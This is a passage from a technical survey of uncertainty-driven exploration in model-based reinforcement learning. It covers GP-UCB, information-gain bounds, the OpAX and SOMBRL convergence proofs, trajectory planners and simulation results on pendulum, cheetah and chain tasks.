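| 1 | 20 | 2 | 22 | 24 | 28 |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 21 | 27 | 39 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 45 |

The engineer tries gait 1 if $\beta = 1$, gait 2 if $\beta = 2$ and gait 3 if $\beta = 4$. Gait 3 is by far the slowest on current evidence, and it is chosen only because the model's prediction for it is so uncertain.

Dividing every score by $\beta$ leaves the ranking unchanged and gives $\mu_n(x)/\beta+\sigma_n(x)$. As $\beta$ grows, the first term tends to zero, and in the limit the rule is maximum-variance sampling. If the predicted means span a range of width $\Delta$, the chosen candidate's standard deviation is within $\Delta/\beta$ of the largest available. The means in the table span 15, so at $\beta=100$ the chosen standard deviation is at most 0.15 below the maximum.

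That limit is a poor choice when the goal is to make a robot go fast. Srinivas and colleagues compared GP-UCB with several other rules, including maximum variance, on temperature readings from 46 sensors in a building. They measured regret, which is how far each choice falls short of the best possible one. GP-UCB and expected improvement, which scores a candidate by how far it is likely to beat the best result so far, clearly did better than the rest. Maximum-variance sampling keeps measuring cold areas long after it is clear that the hottest spot is elsewhere.

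### The maximum information gain

The guarantees for GP-UCB depend on a quantity that also matters to an explorer with no interest in maxima. Srinivas and colleagues define the maximum information gain $\gamma_N$ as the most that any $N$ measurements could reveal about $f$:

$$\gamma_N=\max_{|A|=N}\;\tfrac12\ln\det\!\big(I+\sigma^{-2}K_A\big),$$

where $A$ is a set of $N$ places to measure and $K_A$ holds their similarities. This is the log-determinant formula for the information from a trajectory, maximised over all possible sets of points.

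If the values at different places were unrelated, every measurement would provide the same amount of information. With an initial variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, 100 measurements would provide 120 nats. In a smooth function, each measurement also provides information about nearby values, so later measurements add less and $\gamma_N$ grows more slowly than $N$. The growth rate depends on the kernel and the number of inputs $d$. Srinivas and colleagues prove that $\gamma_N$ grows no faster than $d\ln N$ for linear functions and $(\ln N)^{d+1}$ for the squared-exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions.

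For the rougher Matérn kernels, with smoothness $\nu$, the growth is a power of $N$. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi, 2026) gives the current rate as $N^{d/(2\nu+d)}$, up to logarithmic factors. With $\nu=2.5$ and two inputs, a hundredfold increase in data multiplies this quantity by less than four. With 24 inputs, the total number of state and action variables for a simulated cheetah, the factor is 45. In high dimensions, then, the theory allows the hundredth measurement to be nearly as informative as the first, which also means that learning the whole function takes a very large number of measurements.

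A short argument turns $\gamma_N$ into a limit on what the model can still be unsure about. The information from a sequence of measurements is the sum of $\tfrac12\ln(1+\sigma_{n-1}^2(x_n)/\sigma^2)$, where each variance takes account of the measurements before it. Under maximum-variance sampling these terms never increase, since new data cannot raise the variance anywhere. The last term is therefore no larger than the average, and the average is at most $\gamma_N/N$. Rearranging gives

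$$\max_x\sigma_{N-1}^2(x)\;\le\;\sigma^2\big(e^{2\gamma_N/N}-1\big).$$

If 100 measurements can provide at most 10 nats of information and the noise variance is 0.1, the remaining variance is at most 0.022 everywhere. Proofs that an exploring agent eventually learns its dynamics use a version of this argument adapted to trajectories.

The proof of the guarantee for GP-UCB is similar. Suppose every true value lies within $\beta$ standard deviations of its predicted mean. The chosen point has the highest upper bound, so that bound is at least as high as the true maximum, and the regret is at most $2\beta\sigma_n(x)$. Regret can be large only where the standard deviation is large, and a measurement there is informative. Since the total information is at most $\gamma_N$, the total regret is at most a constant times $\beta\sqrt{N\gamma_N}$.

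### Why a greedy choice comes close to the best

Finding the set of $N$ points that is most informative about the dynamics is computationally intractable in general. A greedy algorithm instead adds one point at a time, choosing the most informative one given those already chosen. If the noise is equal everywhere, this is the point where the model's predictive variance is highest.

The 63% guarantee for placing sensors this way follows from submodularity, the diminishing returns of information gain. Suppose the best set of $N$ points gives $F^*$ nats and the greedy algorithm has gained $F_n$ so far. Adding the best set would bring the total to at least $F^*$. By submodularity, the gains from adding each of those $N$ points alone sum to at least $F^*-F_n$, so at least one point gives a gain of $(F^*-F_n)/N$ or more. The greedy choice is at least as good as that point. Each step therefore reduces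 the gap to $F^*$ by at least a fraction $1/N$, and after $N$ steps the gap is at most $(1-1/N)^N F^*$, which is less than $F^*/e$.

In practice the loss can be much smaller. In the earlier example of three correlated points in a row, all three are equally informative at first. If a greedy algorithm picks the middle point and then an end, it gains 2.14 nats, compared with 2.36 nats for the best pair, the two ends.

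### Designs fixed in advance

When the kernel is fixed, a GP's variance doesn't depend on the measured values, so a maximum-variance sampler that can measure anywhere could choose all its measurement points before taking any measurements. Srinivas and colleagues use this to compute an upper limit on $\gamma_N$ for a particular problem. They run the greedy rule on a computer, without evaluating $f$, and divide the information it collects by 0.63.

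Ignoring the results when choosing where to sample makes the statistics easier, though it may seem wasteful. *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues, 2021) studies an algorithm that samples at maximum variance $N$ times and then returns the point with the highest predicted mean. It proves that this final answer falls short of the true maximum by an amount of order $\sqrt{\gamma_N/N}$, up to logarithmic factors, and that for common kernels no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The earlier guarantee for GP-UCB was $\gamma_N/\sqrt N$, which need not shrink in high dimensions, since $\gamma_N$ can grow faster than $\sqrt N$.

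The difference comes from the width of the confidence intervals. When points are chosen independently of the noise, the errors average out as usual. GP-UCB returns to points that gave high results, some of them by luck, so its intervals must be wider to stay valid. With 1,000 candidate points, $\gamma$ equal to 50 nats and 95% confidence, the formulas that Takeno and colleagues quote give a half-width of $B+4.6$ standard deviations for points fixed in advance and $B+10.3$ for adaptive ones, where $B$ bounds the complexity of $f$.

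Vakili and colleagues say that neither their theory nor their experiments show that maximum variance is the better optimiser in practice. The regret it accumulates during the search grows in proportion to $N$, because it never stops measuring poor candidates. Takeno and colleagues call the practical effectiveness of such non-adaptive methods "often limited". They modify GP-UCB by adding artificial noise to each result in two opposite ways, which yields two copies of the result with independent errors. One copy guides the search and the other supplies the confidence intervals, and the modified algorithm also has a near-optimal guarantee. The gap between the guarantees also narrows if $f$ is a random draw from the GP the algorithm uses and is smooth enough. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) shows that the original GP-UCB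 then has a total regret of the order of $\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors.

Krause and Guestrin, in *Nonmyopic Active Learning of Gaussian Processes*, study an old question in environmental monitoring: when does choosing each location in light of earlier readings do significantly better than fixing all the locations beforehand? If the aim is to reduce variance and the kernel is known, the readings cannot improve the choice of locations. They can if the kernel has to be learned, for instance how quickly similarity falls with distance, because the variance then depends indirectly on the readings. In an ensemble, by contrast, the outcomes used for training directly affect how far the members disagree.

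### An agent has to travel to its measurements

Shyam and colleagues write that their exploration algorithm "can be seen as a form of Bayesian Optimization", with a search inside the model to plan each round of data collection. The loop is the same, and disagreement serves as the acquisition function. But the two methods collect data for different purposes. Once GP-UCB has found a good gait, it can ignore any gait whose upper bound is below the good gait's performance, even if the model is still very uncertain about it. An explorer can't rule out options this way, because a dynamics model predicts where the system will go, and no next state is better than another until someone supplies a task.

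The more serious difference is that the engineer can try any gait next, while an agent usually has to travel to the state it wants to measure. Some simulators remove that restriction. Mehta, Paria and colleagues (2021), in *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study problems where the learner may query any state and action, such as plasma control for nuclear fusion. Simulating 200 milliseconds of plasma can take an hour, so the learner needs to use few queries. Their acquisition function targets the information that one task requires.

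They also cite theory on how much free queries help. In a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows like $SA$ with free queries, compared with $S^2A$ in an older bound for an agent that must collect its data in trajectories. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 400 compared with 40,000, before multiplying by factors for accuracy and confidence. The larger number is an upper bound, so an agent that collects trajectories may need fewer samples than it suggests.

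Observed outcomes also matter again because the agent has to travel to the states it samples. Suppose the pendulum hangs still and the agent applies one unit of torque. The recorded input is the same whether the motor is strong or weak, so with a fixed kernel the GP's variance is the same at every state and action. But the outcome changes the model's mean, which predicts after a large movement that steady torque will lift the pendulum high, and after a small one that the agent will have to rock it back and forth. The same places are uncertain in both cases, but the agent needs different torques to reach them, so a list of torques written in advance could work with one motor and fail with the other.

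*Active Learning of Flows from Curve Observations using Gaussian Processes* identifies this circularity as the fundamental difficulty: planning a trajectory requires a model, but collecting data for the model requires a trajectory into regions where the model is uncertain.

### Planning trajectories with GP uncertainty

Buisson-Fenet and colleagues tested several ways of applying the GP criterion to systems that have to move. The most literal one picks the most uncertain state and action anywhere, as if placing a sensor, and then uses a separate controller to steer the system there. The 63% guarantee does not hold for this method in practice.

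The other methods choose the whole action sequence at once. From the current state, the planner maximises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\tfrac12\ln\!\big(2\pi e\,\sigma^2(\hat x_{k+i},u_{k+i})\big),$$

where each predicted state $\hat x$ follows from the one before through the GP's mean. The variance therefore decides where it is worth going, while the mean decides how to get there. Both planners use this score, the one that replans after every step and the one that first completes its plan. Setting $M=1$ gives a greedy version, which picks the most uncertain action in the current state and takes no account of where it leads.

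They compared these methods with two signals that engineers commonly use to identify an unknown system. One switches the input between two levels in a pseudorandom pattern, and the other, a chirp, is an oscillation whose frequency changes over time. The five simulated systems ranged from a pendulum with two state dimensions to a half-cheetah with 18. Every method started from the same resting position and collected the same amount of data. The final prediction errors, averaged over 10 runs for the replanning version and 100 for the rest, were:

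| Method | Pendulum | Two-link arm | Double pendulum on cart | Unicycle | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudorandom switching | 5.7 | 5.2 | 2.00 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| Chirp | 9.0 | 11.1 | 1.89 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Pick a target, then steer | 5.8 | 6.9 | 2.03 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| Greedy, one step | 9.9 | 11.3 | 1.92 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Plan, replan every step | 1.4 | 5.2 | 1.79 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Plan, execute in full | 2.5 | 5.0 | 1.79 | 3.0 | 4.8 |

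The greedy rule is nearly optimal for placing sensors, but it had the largest error on both the pendulum and the arm. On the pendulum it visited 10.5% of the region of interest, compared with 22% for pseudorandom switching and 46% for the planner that replanned at every step. An action that looks informative now can leave the pendulum near the bottom, where there is little more to learn.

Planning gave the lowest error on every system. Its error was three quarters lower than that of pseudorandom switching on the pendulum, and 18% lower on the half-cheetah. On the arm, switching did about as well, and on the unicycle the differences were smaller than the spread between runs. Buisson-Fenet and colleagues note that switching explores surprisingly well when a system is close to linear. They also set the input limits so that exploring would be neither too easy nor too hard, which favours methods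 that plan. Covering more of the region didn't always lower the error. On the half-cheetah, the greedy method covered 67% of the region and switching covered 51%, yet switching ended with the lower error.

Later work changed the score and the length of the plan. In *A Receding Horizon Approach for Simultaneous Active Learning and Control*, Le and Nghiem (2021) replace the sum of entropies with the exact joint entropy of all planned steps, which removes the double counting. In simulations of an autonomous racing car, they report much better training data and solving times that look promising for real-time use.

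A better score doesn't help if the model's variance is already low everywhere the plan can reach. *Active Learning of Flows from Curve Observations* tested the two planners of Buisson-Fenet and colleagues on a mass attached to a spring, with a horizon of 20 steps and 15 different kernel settings. Starting with no data, the version that replans every step reduced the model's error by a median of 12.66, from an initial 13.4. When the model was given 100 accurate measurements around the starting point, the median reduction fell to 0.03, although another method reduced the error by as much as 10.6 with its best setting. The variance near the start was low and almost flat, so the planner had no direction in which to improve its plan. A sampler that could query any point directly would have measured somewhere else.

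One of the paper's own methods extends the plan until the real trajectory might have drifted too far from the predicted one, so plans are longer where the model is more accurate. With the same 100 measurements, the version that replans every step reduced the error by a median of 4.76. Starting with no data, it was more cautious than the fixed-horizon planner and reduced the error by 9.41.

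## Proofs of convergence: planning informative trajectories with an imperfect model

An exploring agent plans its route with the same model it is trying to correct, so a plan may miss its target, or planning may fail to find a route that would have worked. A proof of convergence has to show that the agent learns the dynamics anyway, and how fast.

Planners differ in which version of the dynamics they treat as true. For example, suppose a small car can drive left to a patch of gravel, where it would gain 3 nats of information, or right up a steep ramp. The ground beyond the ramp, which the car has never crossed, would yield 10 nats. One of the car's five models predicts that the motor is strong enough for the car to reach the top. The other four predict that the car will roll back after gaining 1 nat.

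A planner that uses the mean model averages the five predictions, and on average the car stalls, so it scores the ramp at 1 nat and goes left. Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, picks one of the five models at random at the start of each episode and plans as if that model were true, so it drives right in about one episode out of five. A common variant simulates each plan many times with different models and averages the scores, which gives the ramp 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 nats, slightly below the gravel's score. An optimistic planner uses whichever plausible model gives the highest score, so it tries the ramp at once.

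| Planner | Score for left | Score for right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean model | 3 | 1 | Left |
| One sampled model | 3 | 10 or 1 | Right in one episode out of five |
| Average over sampled models | 3 | 2.8 | Left |
| Optimistic | 3 | 10 | Right |

If the motor turns out to be weak, the optimistic planner gains only 1 nat from the episode, but the attempt rules out the model it wrongly relied on. The mean planner doesn't stay on the left forever either, because each visit to the gravel leaves less information to gain there. Once that gain drops below 1 nat, the planner tries the ramp, but only because the models' predictions for the ramp differ.

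### How OpAX plans

Sukhija and colleagues built their algorithm, OpAX, around an optimistic planner. Ideally, an agent would choose a whole series of policies that together yield the most information, but this is hard even when the dynamics are known. OpAX instead chooses one policy per episode, given the data so far. It scores a trajectory of $T$ steps by the sum of logarithms that bounds its information from above:

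$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{d_x}\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_{n-1,j}^2(x_t,u_t)}{\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state dimensions and $\sigma_{n-1,j}$ is the model's standard deviation for dimension $j$ after $n-1$ episodes.

To compute this sum, the planner needs to know which states $x_t$ a policy will reach, and that depends on the true dynamics. OpAX lets the planner choose them, within limits. For every state and action, the model supplies a mean and a standard deviation, and the true next state should lie within $\beta$ standard deviations of the mean. An extra control $\eta$, with one component between −1 and 1 for each state dimension, selects a point in that interval:

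$$\hat x_{t+1}=\mu_{n-1}(\hat x_t,u_t)+\beta_{n-1}\,\sigma_{n-1}(\hat x_t,u_t)\,\eta(\hat x_t)+w_t.$$

Suppose the model predicts that the pendulum's next speed will be 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and $\beta$ is 2. Setting $\eta$ to −1 gives a speed of 0.6, setting it to 1 gives 1.4, and the planner can choose any speed in between. Sebastian Curi, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause introduced this "hallucinated" control in 2020 for agents that pursue a task.

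The planner searches for the torques and $\eta$ together, treating $\eta$ as one extra control for each state dimension, so standard planners can handle the problem. The agent then discards $\eta$, applies the torque policy to the real pendulum and retrains the model on the resulting data. If the real dynamics lie within the intervals, some choice of $\eta$ reproduces them, so the planned score is at least as high as the best score any policy could achieve on the real pendulum.

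In *SOMBRL*, Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) call the extra controls prohibitive in high dimensions. One of their test systems, a simulated humanoid with 67 state dimensions and 21 actions, would need 88 controls.

### The bound on remaining uncertainty

The convergence proof for OpAX rests on four main assumptions:

- **Calibrated uncertainty.** With high probability, the true next state (before noise) lies within $\beta$ standard deviations of the mean, for every state and action, in every dimension and after every episode.
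- **Smooth dynamics.** Similar states and actions lead to similar next states. The policies and the uncertainty estimates also vary smoothly.
- **Known Gaussian noise.** The noise has the same known variance everywhere and is independent from step to step.
- **Repeated episodes.** The agent acts for $T$ steps, starts again, and can do this as often as it likes.

For a GP, calibration follows if the true dynamics have bounded complexity under the chosen kernel. After $N$ episodes, Sukhija and colleagues prove, the remaining uncertainty satisfies

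$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{z\in\tau^{\pi}}\;\tfrac12\sum_{j}\sigma_{N,j}^2(z)\Big]\;\le\;\mathcal{O}\!\left(\beta_N\,T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_N}{N}}\right)$$

with high probability, where $\gamma_N$ is the maximum information gain. The left side takes the policy that would run into the most uncertainty and looks at the most uncertain point on its trajectory $\tau^\pi$.

The proof adapts the averaging argument for maximum-variance sampling to whole trajectories. After $N$ episodes, the best available score is at most the average of the best scores available in each episode so far. The agent did not run the policies with those scores, but the predicted scores of its optimistic plans were at least as high. A plan scores less than predicted only where the hallucinated next state differs from the real one, and that difference is at most $(1+\sqrt{d_x})\,\beta$ times the model's standard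 deviation there. A wrong prediction can lower the score by at most the score of an episode, which is proportional to $T$, so the total shortfall is of order $T\beta$ times the sum of the standard deviations that the agent encountered. Over $NT$ steps, this sum is at most of order $\sqrt{NT\gamma_N}$. Dividing $T\beta\sqrt{NT\gamma_N}$ by $N$ gives the bound.

A plan can fail only if it leads the agent through states where the model is uncertain, and there the agent collects useful data. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) uses the same principle and adds constraints that keep the agent safe under every plausible model.

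If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ stayed fixed, quadrupling the number of episodes would halve the bound. But $\beta$ grows like $\sqrt{\gamma}$, so the bound shrinks to zero only if $\gamma^2$ grows more slowly than $N$. This condition holds for linear and squared-exponential kernels. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness 2.5, it holds only with fewer than five inputs, which includes the pendulum, with three, but not the simulated cheetah, with 24.

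The bound also grows with the length of an episode, but longer plans can still work better. *Information-theoretic receding-horizon active learning of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2026) compared planning horizons of 2, 5, 10 and 15 steps on a system with two stable states. Over 20 random runs, longer horizons generally left less uncertainty, though individual runs varied.

The known Gaussian noise keeps the bound's dependence on $T$ moderate. Two Gaussians with slightly different means overlap almost completely, so a small error in the predicted next state has little effect on the expected score of the remaining steps. Sukhija and colleagues also cover sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's but whose shape is otherwise unknown. If such noise takes only a few values, the two distributions may not overlap at all. The proof therefore compares trajectories that start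 slightly apart, and the distance between them can grow exponentially, even in some linear systems. As a result, the bound contains $\beta^T$ instead of $\beta$. With $\beta=2$ and $T=200$, the values in the pendulum experiments with ensembles, that factor is about $10^{60}$, which makes the bound useless for any feasible experiment.

Even with Gaussian noise, the theorem guarantees convergence only for the states and actions that some allowed policy can reach within $T$ steps of the start. If episodes are too short for the pendulum to swing up, the model can stay wrong about the upright position forever without contradicting the theorem. The error would show up immediately in a task that starts with the pendulum upright.

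A separate result covers later tasks with bounded costs. The cost of the resulting policy is within order $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible once $\beta^{3/2}T^{11/4}(\gamma/N)^{1/4}$ falls below $\epsilon$. Because of the fourth root, halving the guaranteed gap takes at least 16 times as many episodes. The guarantee also assumes that the planner picks the policy with the lowest cost under the worst plausible dynamics. In their experiments, Sukhija and colleagues instead planned the tasks with the mean model.

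### OpAX in simulation

Those experiments compared OpAX with two other active explorers that used different planners. One planned with the mean model, and the other averaged over sampled models. The other baselines were H-UCRL, the task-driven optimistic learner of Curi and colleagues, and an agent that acted at random. The simulated systems had between 2 and 58 state dimensions. The experiments used ten random seeds for most tasks and three for the largest system.

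On the pendulum, all three active explorers reduced a GP's uncertainty at about the same rate. With ensembles, OpAX ended with slightly lower uncertainty than the other two. The three were also close on most of the later tasks, which included reaching a target, swimming and running. All three did considerably better than random exploration, which never produced a model good enough to drive the car out of the valley. The planner that averaged over samples was slightly worse than the other two on that task.

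OpAX matched H-UCRL on the tasks H-UCRL had trained for. On three new tasks, including swimming away from a target and running backwards, the active explorers did much better than H-UCRL. In these tests, exploring for uncertainty instead of a single reward mattered far more than the choice of planner.

The 58-dimensional system was a robot arm with four blocks to pick up, throw and flip. OpAX did at least as well as the best alternative on all three tasks. The alternatives included CEE-US, an earlier exploration method for this kind of problem, although every method used a simpler network than the original CEE-US to save computation. But this test used a heuristic version of OpAX. At each step, its planner chose which of five networks would predict the next state, instead of choosing any point in a confidence interval. In the smaller systems, the researchers fixed $\beta$ at 1 or 2, whereas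 the theory calls for a value that grows with the data. The results are evidence that the method works, but they don't test the theorem closely.

### Later proofs for other planners

In 2023, Sukhija and colleagues described the optimistic planner as crucial to their guarantee. Two 2025 papers, with several of the same authors, prove convergence without an optimistic planner.

SOMBRL plans with the mean model and maximises $r+\lambda\|\sigma\|$, the task reward plus a weighted uncertainty bonus. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues show that if $\lambda$ is of order $\sqrt{\gamma}$, the planned total is, with high probability, at least as high as the true return of every policy. The mean model's estimate of a policy's return can be wrong only if the policy passes through uncertain states, and the bonus for those states is large enough to cover the error. The planner is therefore optimistic without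 hallucinated controls. The total regret over $N$ episodes is at most of order $\gamma^{3/2}\sqrt N$, a factor of $\sqrt{\gamma}$ worse than the best earlier result for an optimistic planner. For sub-Gaussian noise, however, their analysis removes a factor exponential in $T$ that the proof of an earlier bound for task-driven agents had introduced unnecessarily.

As $\lambda$ grows, the task reward becomes negligible and the agent only explores. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues also bound the number of samples needed in this case, which covers explorers that plan with the mean model, such as that of Buisson-Fenet and colleagues. In the ramp example, a calibrated model that wrongly predicts a stall must be uncertain about the ramp, so the ramp has a positive score and the mean planner eventually goes there.

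With GP models, SOMBRL outperformed H-UCRL on the pendulum and the car in the valley, and H-UCRL took about three times as much computing time. The paper attributes H-UCRL's weaker results to the difficulty of solving the optimistic planning problem in practice.

*Sample-efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (Iten, Treven and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to continuous-time systems. The planner may use any sufficiently smooth model within the confidence intervals. For pure exploration, the uncertainty along any trajectory, integrated over time, is at most of order $\sqrt{\mathcal I_N^3/N}$ after $N$ episodes, where $\mathcal I_N$ is the largest total squared uncertainty the agent could encounter in those episodes. The agent has to measure more often in later episodes, because with a fixed number of measurements per episode the time between them would never shrink.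 With $n$ evenly spaced measurements in episode $n$, $\mathcal I_N$ is of order $\gamma_N+\ln N$. The bound then shrinks only if $\gamma_N^3$ grows more slowly than $N$, which is a stricter condition than the one for OpAX. Even the pendulum has too many inputs to meet this condition with the same Matérn kernel as before.

In simulation, Iten and colleagues' purely exploratory agent did best on the unseen task in all seven environments. The version that also pursued a reward generally did best on the task it had trained on.

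*Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof for the planner that samples one model per episode, when the agent has a task reward. The proof assumes that the true dynamics are a random draw from the agent's GP. The average loss of reward per episode is then at most of order $T^{3/2}\sqrt{\gamma/N}$, up to logarithmic factors. This is the OpAX expression without $\beta$, and with $\gamma$ as the expected information gain, which never grows faster than the maximum information gain.

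Flynn and colleagues also point out a gap in many earlier proofs. Gaussian noise can push the state any distance, so every new state could lie far from all the earlier ones. The maximum information gain then grows in proportion to the number of steps, and a bound that contains it may never shrink. They close the gap by showing that, under their assumptions and with high probability, the states visited by any algorithm stay within a ball whose radius grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. The OpAX bound also combines Gaussian noise with the maximum information gain, so it needs the states to stay within a limited region too.

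### If the model is confidently wrong

The proofs for exploration bound the model's estimate of its uncertainty. Inferring low error from low uncertainty requires the calibration assumption. A GP meets this assumption if its kernel suits the true dynamics, but an abrupt change in the dynamics, such as when a foot hits the ground, may violate it.

No comparable result exists for neural ensembles. Sukhija and colleagues point to recalibration, which rescales the predicted uncertainty to match the errors observed on known data. But the agent has data only from states it has visited, and the calibration assumption must also hold in the states it hasn't. In the world-model study described earlier, disagreement was almost unrelated to error in the region that random actions reached. Sukhija and colleagues have a theorem for general models, but it depends on a measure of model complexity, and they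 describe bounding that measure in the worst case as an open problem. Iten and colleagues must also assume that uncertainty never rises as data come in, which is true of a GP with a fixed kernel but can fail for a retrained ensemble.

If all five of the car's models had predicted, with almost no variance, that it would roll back down the ramp, every planner in the table would score the ramp near zero. Optimistic planning would not help, because the hallucinated control can only produce outcomes within the confidence intervals, and reaching the top would lie outside them. Once the car had explored the gravel, its measured uncertainty would fall to almost nothing, even though the model was still wrong about the ramp. The pendulum ensembles' falling uncertainty is therefore weaker evidence of learning than success on the later tasks.

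### Keeping every model that fits the data

An ensemble can be confidently wrong because it contains only a few of the models that fit the data. Henaff (2019), in *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces*, analyses an algorithm that keeps all of them. It starts with a large set of candidate models and repeats three steps:

1. Find the policy for which some pair of remaining models makes the most different predictions, summed over the steps of an episode.
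2. Run that policy for a number of episodes.
3. Discard every model whose error on the new data exceeds a threshold.

When no policy makes the remaining models disagree enough, the agent picks any one of them and plans for the task reward. The car would try the ramp early on, because the models with strong and weak motors predict very different final positions.

If two models disagree by more than $\alpha$ about where a policy leads, at least one of them must differ from the true dynamics by more than $\alpha/(4|A|H)$ at some step, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $H$ is the length of an episode. Running the policy exposes that error, which is how exploration makes progress. Henaff then uses a geometric argument to show that the number of rounds grows in proportion to $Hd$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $d$ measures how many independent ways the models can be wrong. The value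 of $d$ is never larger than the number of states, and it can be small even when there are infinitely many states.

With high probability, the final policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible reward after at most

$$\tilde{\mathcal O}\!\left(\frac{H^5d^2|A|^4}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal M||\Pi|}{\delta}\right)$$

episodes, where $|\mathcal M|$ and $|\Pi|$ are the numbers of candidate models and policies and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. This is polynomial, and squaring the number of candidate models at most doubles the logarithm. The numbers are still enormous. With 10 steps, 3 actions, $d=3$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the fraction alone is about 7 billion.

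The proof assumes that the true model is among the candidates and that the planner finds the best policy exactly. The algorithm also has to check every candidate, which is impossible for most large sets. Henaff therefore tested a version with four to eight neural networks, and acknowledges that it could fail if all the networks made the same wrong predictions about an unexplored region with a high reward. In practice, different starting weights and training batches made the networks diverse enough.

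That version learned to drive the car out of the valley in fewer than 300 episodes. A deep Q-network, a standard learner without a model, needed about 1,200, and an agent that added a novelty bonus began to collect reward only after 10,000. In another test, small rewards led agents towards a state from which they could not recover. In the longer versions of this problem, only Henaff's agent found the best reward. While exploring, it collected less reward than the others because it was not pursuing reward. On small mazes, the agent did no better than one that explored at random with the same kind of model, but its advantage grew with maze size.

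### Linear systems

The circular problem is much milder if the dynamics are linear, $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$. The same matrices $A$ and $B$ apply everywhere, so an agent can learn about distant states without visiting them. The remaining question is how much faster it learns with carefully chosen inputs than with random ones.

Between 2018 and 2022, several groups derived upper and lower bounds on the data needed to identify a system using random Gaussian inputs. Wagenmaker and Jamieson studied how to design inputs for a finite amount of data in *Active Learning for Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2020). In *High Effort, Low Gain* (2025), Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli ask when such design is worth the effort. Their learner has to identify the true system from a finite list of candidates, using inputs of limited average power.

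Each wrong candidate has a matrix that measures how well different input patterns separate its predictions from those of the true system. If there is only one wrong candidate, the information from random inputs is proportional to the average of the matrix's eigenvalues, and the information from the best design to the largest. Random inputs are therefore optimal if the eigenvalues are all equal. In one example, only one input affects the unknown part of the system and $d$ others are irrelevant. Random inputs spread their power over all $d+1$, so when $d = 9$ they provide a tenth as much information as a design that uses only the relevant one.

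Chatzikiriakos and colleagues propose an algorithm that samples a candidate model, favouring those that fit the data, and designs the next inputs as if it were the true system. They prove that as the allowed chance of error goes to zero, the amount of data the algorithm needs matches the theoretical minimum up to constant factors. In simulations with four candidates that differed in only a few coefficients, designed inputs identified the system much faster than random ones. With 20 randomly generated alternatives, the gain was much smaller. In both cases, the algorithm did about as well as a version that planned with the true system, even though its early plans often relied on the wrong candidate.

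## Simulation experiments on low-dimensional states: disagreement, surprise and noise

The convergence proofs assume calibrated uncertainty and noise of a known size. Ensembles of neural networks guarantee neither, so the evidence for exploring by disagreement is mostly experimental. Simulations are useful first tests because researchers can repeat a run many times, change one part of the algorithm and add noise wherever they like.

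### MAX: planning inside the ensemble

Shyam and colleagues' algorithm, MAX (Model-Based Active eXploration), trains an exploration policy on trajectories that the ensemble simulates from the agent's current state. At every step, a randomly chosen member of the ensemble generates the next state, and the reward is the divergence among all the members' predictions for that step.

The simplest test used a chain of 50 states. The agent starts one step from the left end, and an episode lasts 59 steps. The two actions have swapped effects in about half of the states, so an agent that always chooses "right" can't reach the far end. Getting there takes at least 48 correct moves, and an agent that acts at random has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in a given episode. MAX used three small networks and Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many action sequences and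 concentrates on the most promising branches. It retrained the networks and replanned after every step. MAX tried all 100 transitions, two for each state, in about 15 episodes, while two baselines had tried only 40% of them after 60 episodes.

Both baselines were reactive versions of the deep Q-network. Shyam and colleagues gave one a bonus the first time it made each transition, using a perfect record of past transitions, which is the best case for such a method. The other kept ten estimates of the long-term reward and followed a different one in each episode. The comparison still favours MAX, because the baselines were also pursuing an external reward, part of which lay at the left end of the chain. They also had no model to plan with, so we can't tell from the chain alone how much of the gap came from planning.

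MAX's own plans on the chain were far from ideal, looping between pairs of uncertain states because of the double counting described earlier. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, derive a reward that removes the double counting. The log determinant of a plan doesn't split into a fixed reward for each state, but it does split into a reward for each step if that reward can depend on the steps before it:

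$$r_t=\ln\!\big(K_{tt}+\sigma^2 d-k_t^\top \tilde K_{<t}^{-1}k_t\big).$$

Here $K_{tt}$ is the disagreement at step $t$ and $\sigma^2 d$ is the noise variance summed over the $d$ state dimensions. The last term is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps of the same plan already account for. For the two correlated states in the earlier example (variance 1, correlation 0.9, noise variance 0.1), the quantity in brackets falls from 1.1 at the first state to 0.36 at the second.

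Five networks provide only four independent directions of uncertainty, too few for a plan of 15 steps. Joseph and colleagues therefore compare two steps by multiplying each network's deviations at one step by its deviations at the other, dimension by dimension, and adding up the products. The score can then distinguish up to 15 directions. When they left this out, their agent's coverage of a simulated maze stopped rising early in training.

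They compared the new reward with plain disagreement, using the same ensemble and five runs per task. In a grid world of several rooms, the agent with the new reward succeeded in about ten times as many episodes. It also covered the maze sooner. Plain disagreement, however, reached full coverage first on a task with only a few arrangements of objects to discover. The gain was largest where consecutive steps tend to test the same thing the model hasn't learned, as when a legged robot is still learning to walk.

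### Separating planning from the choice of score

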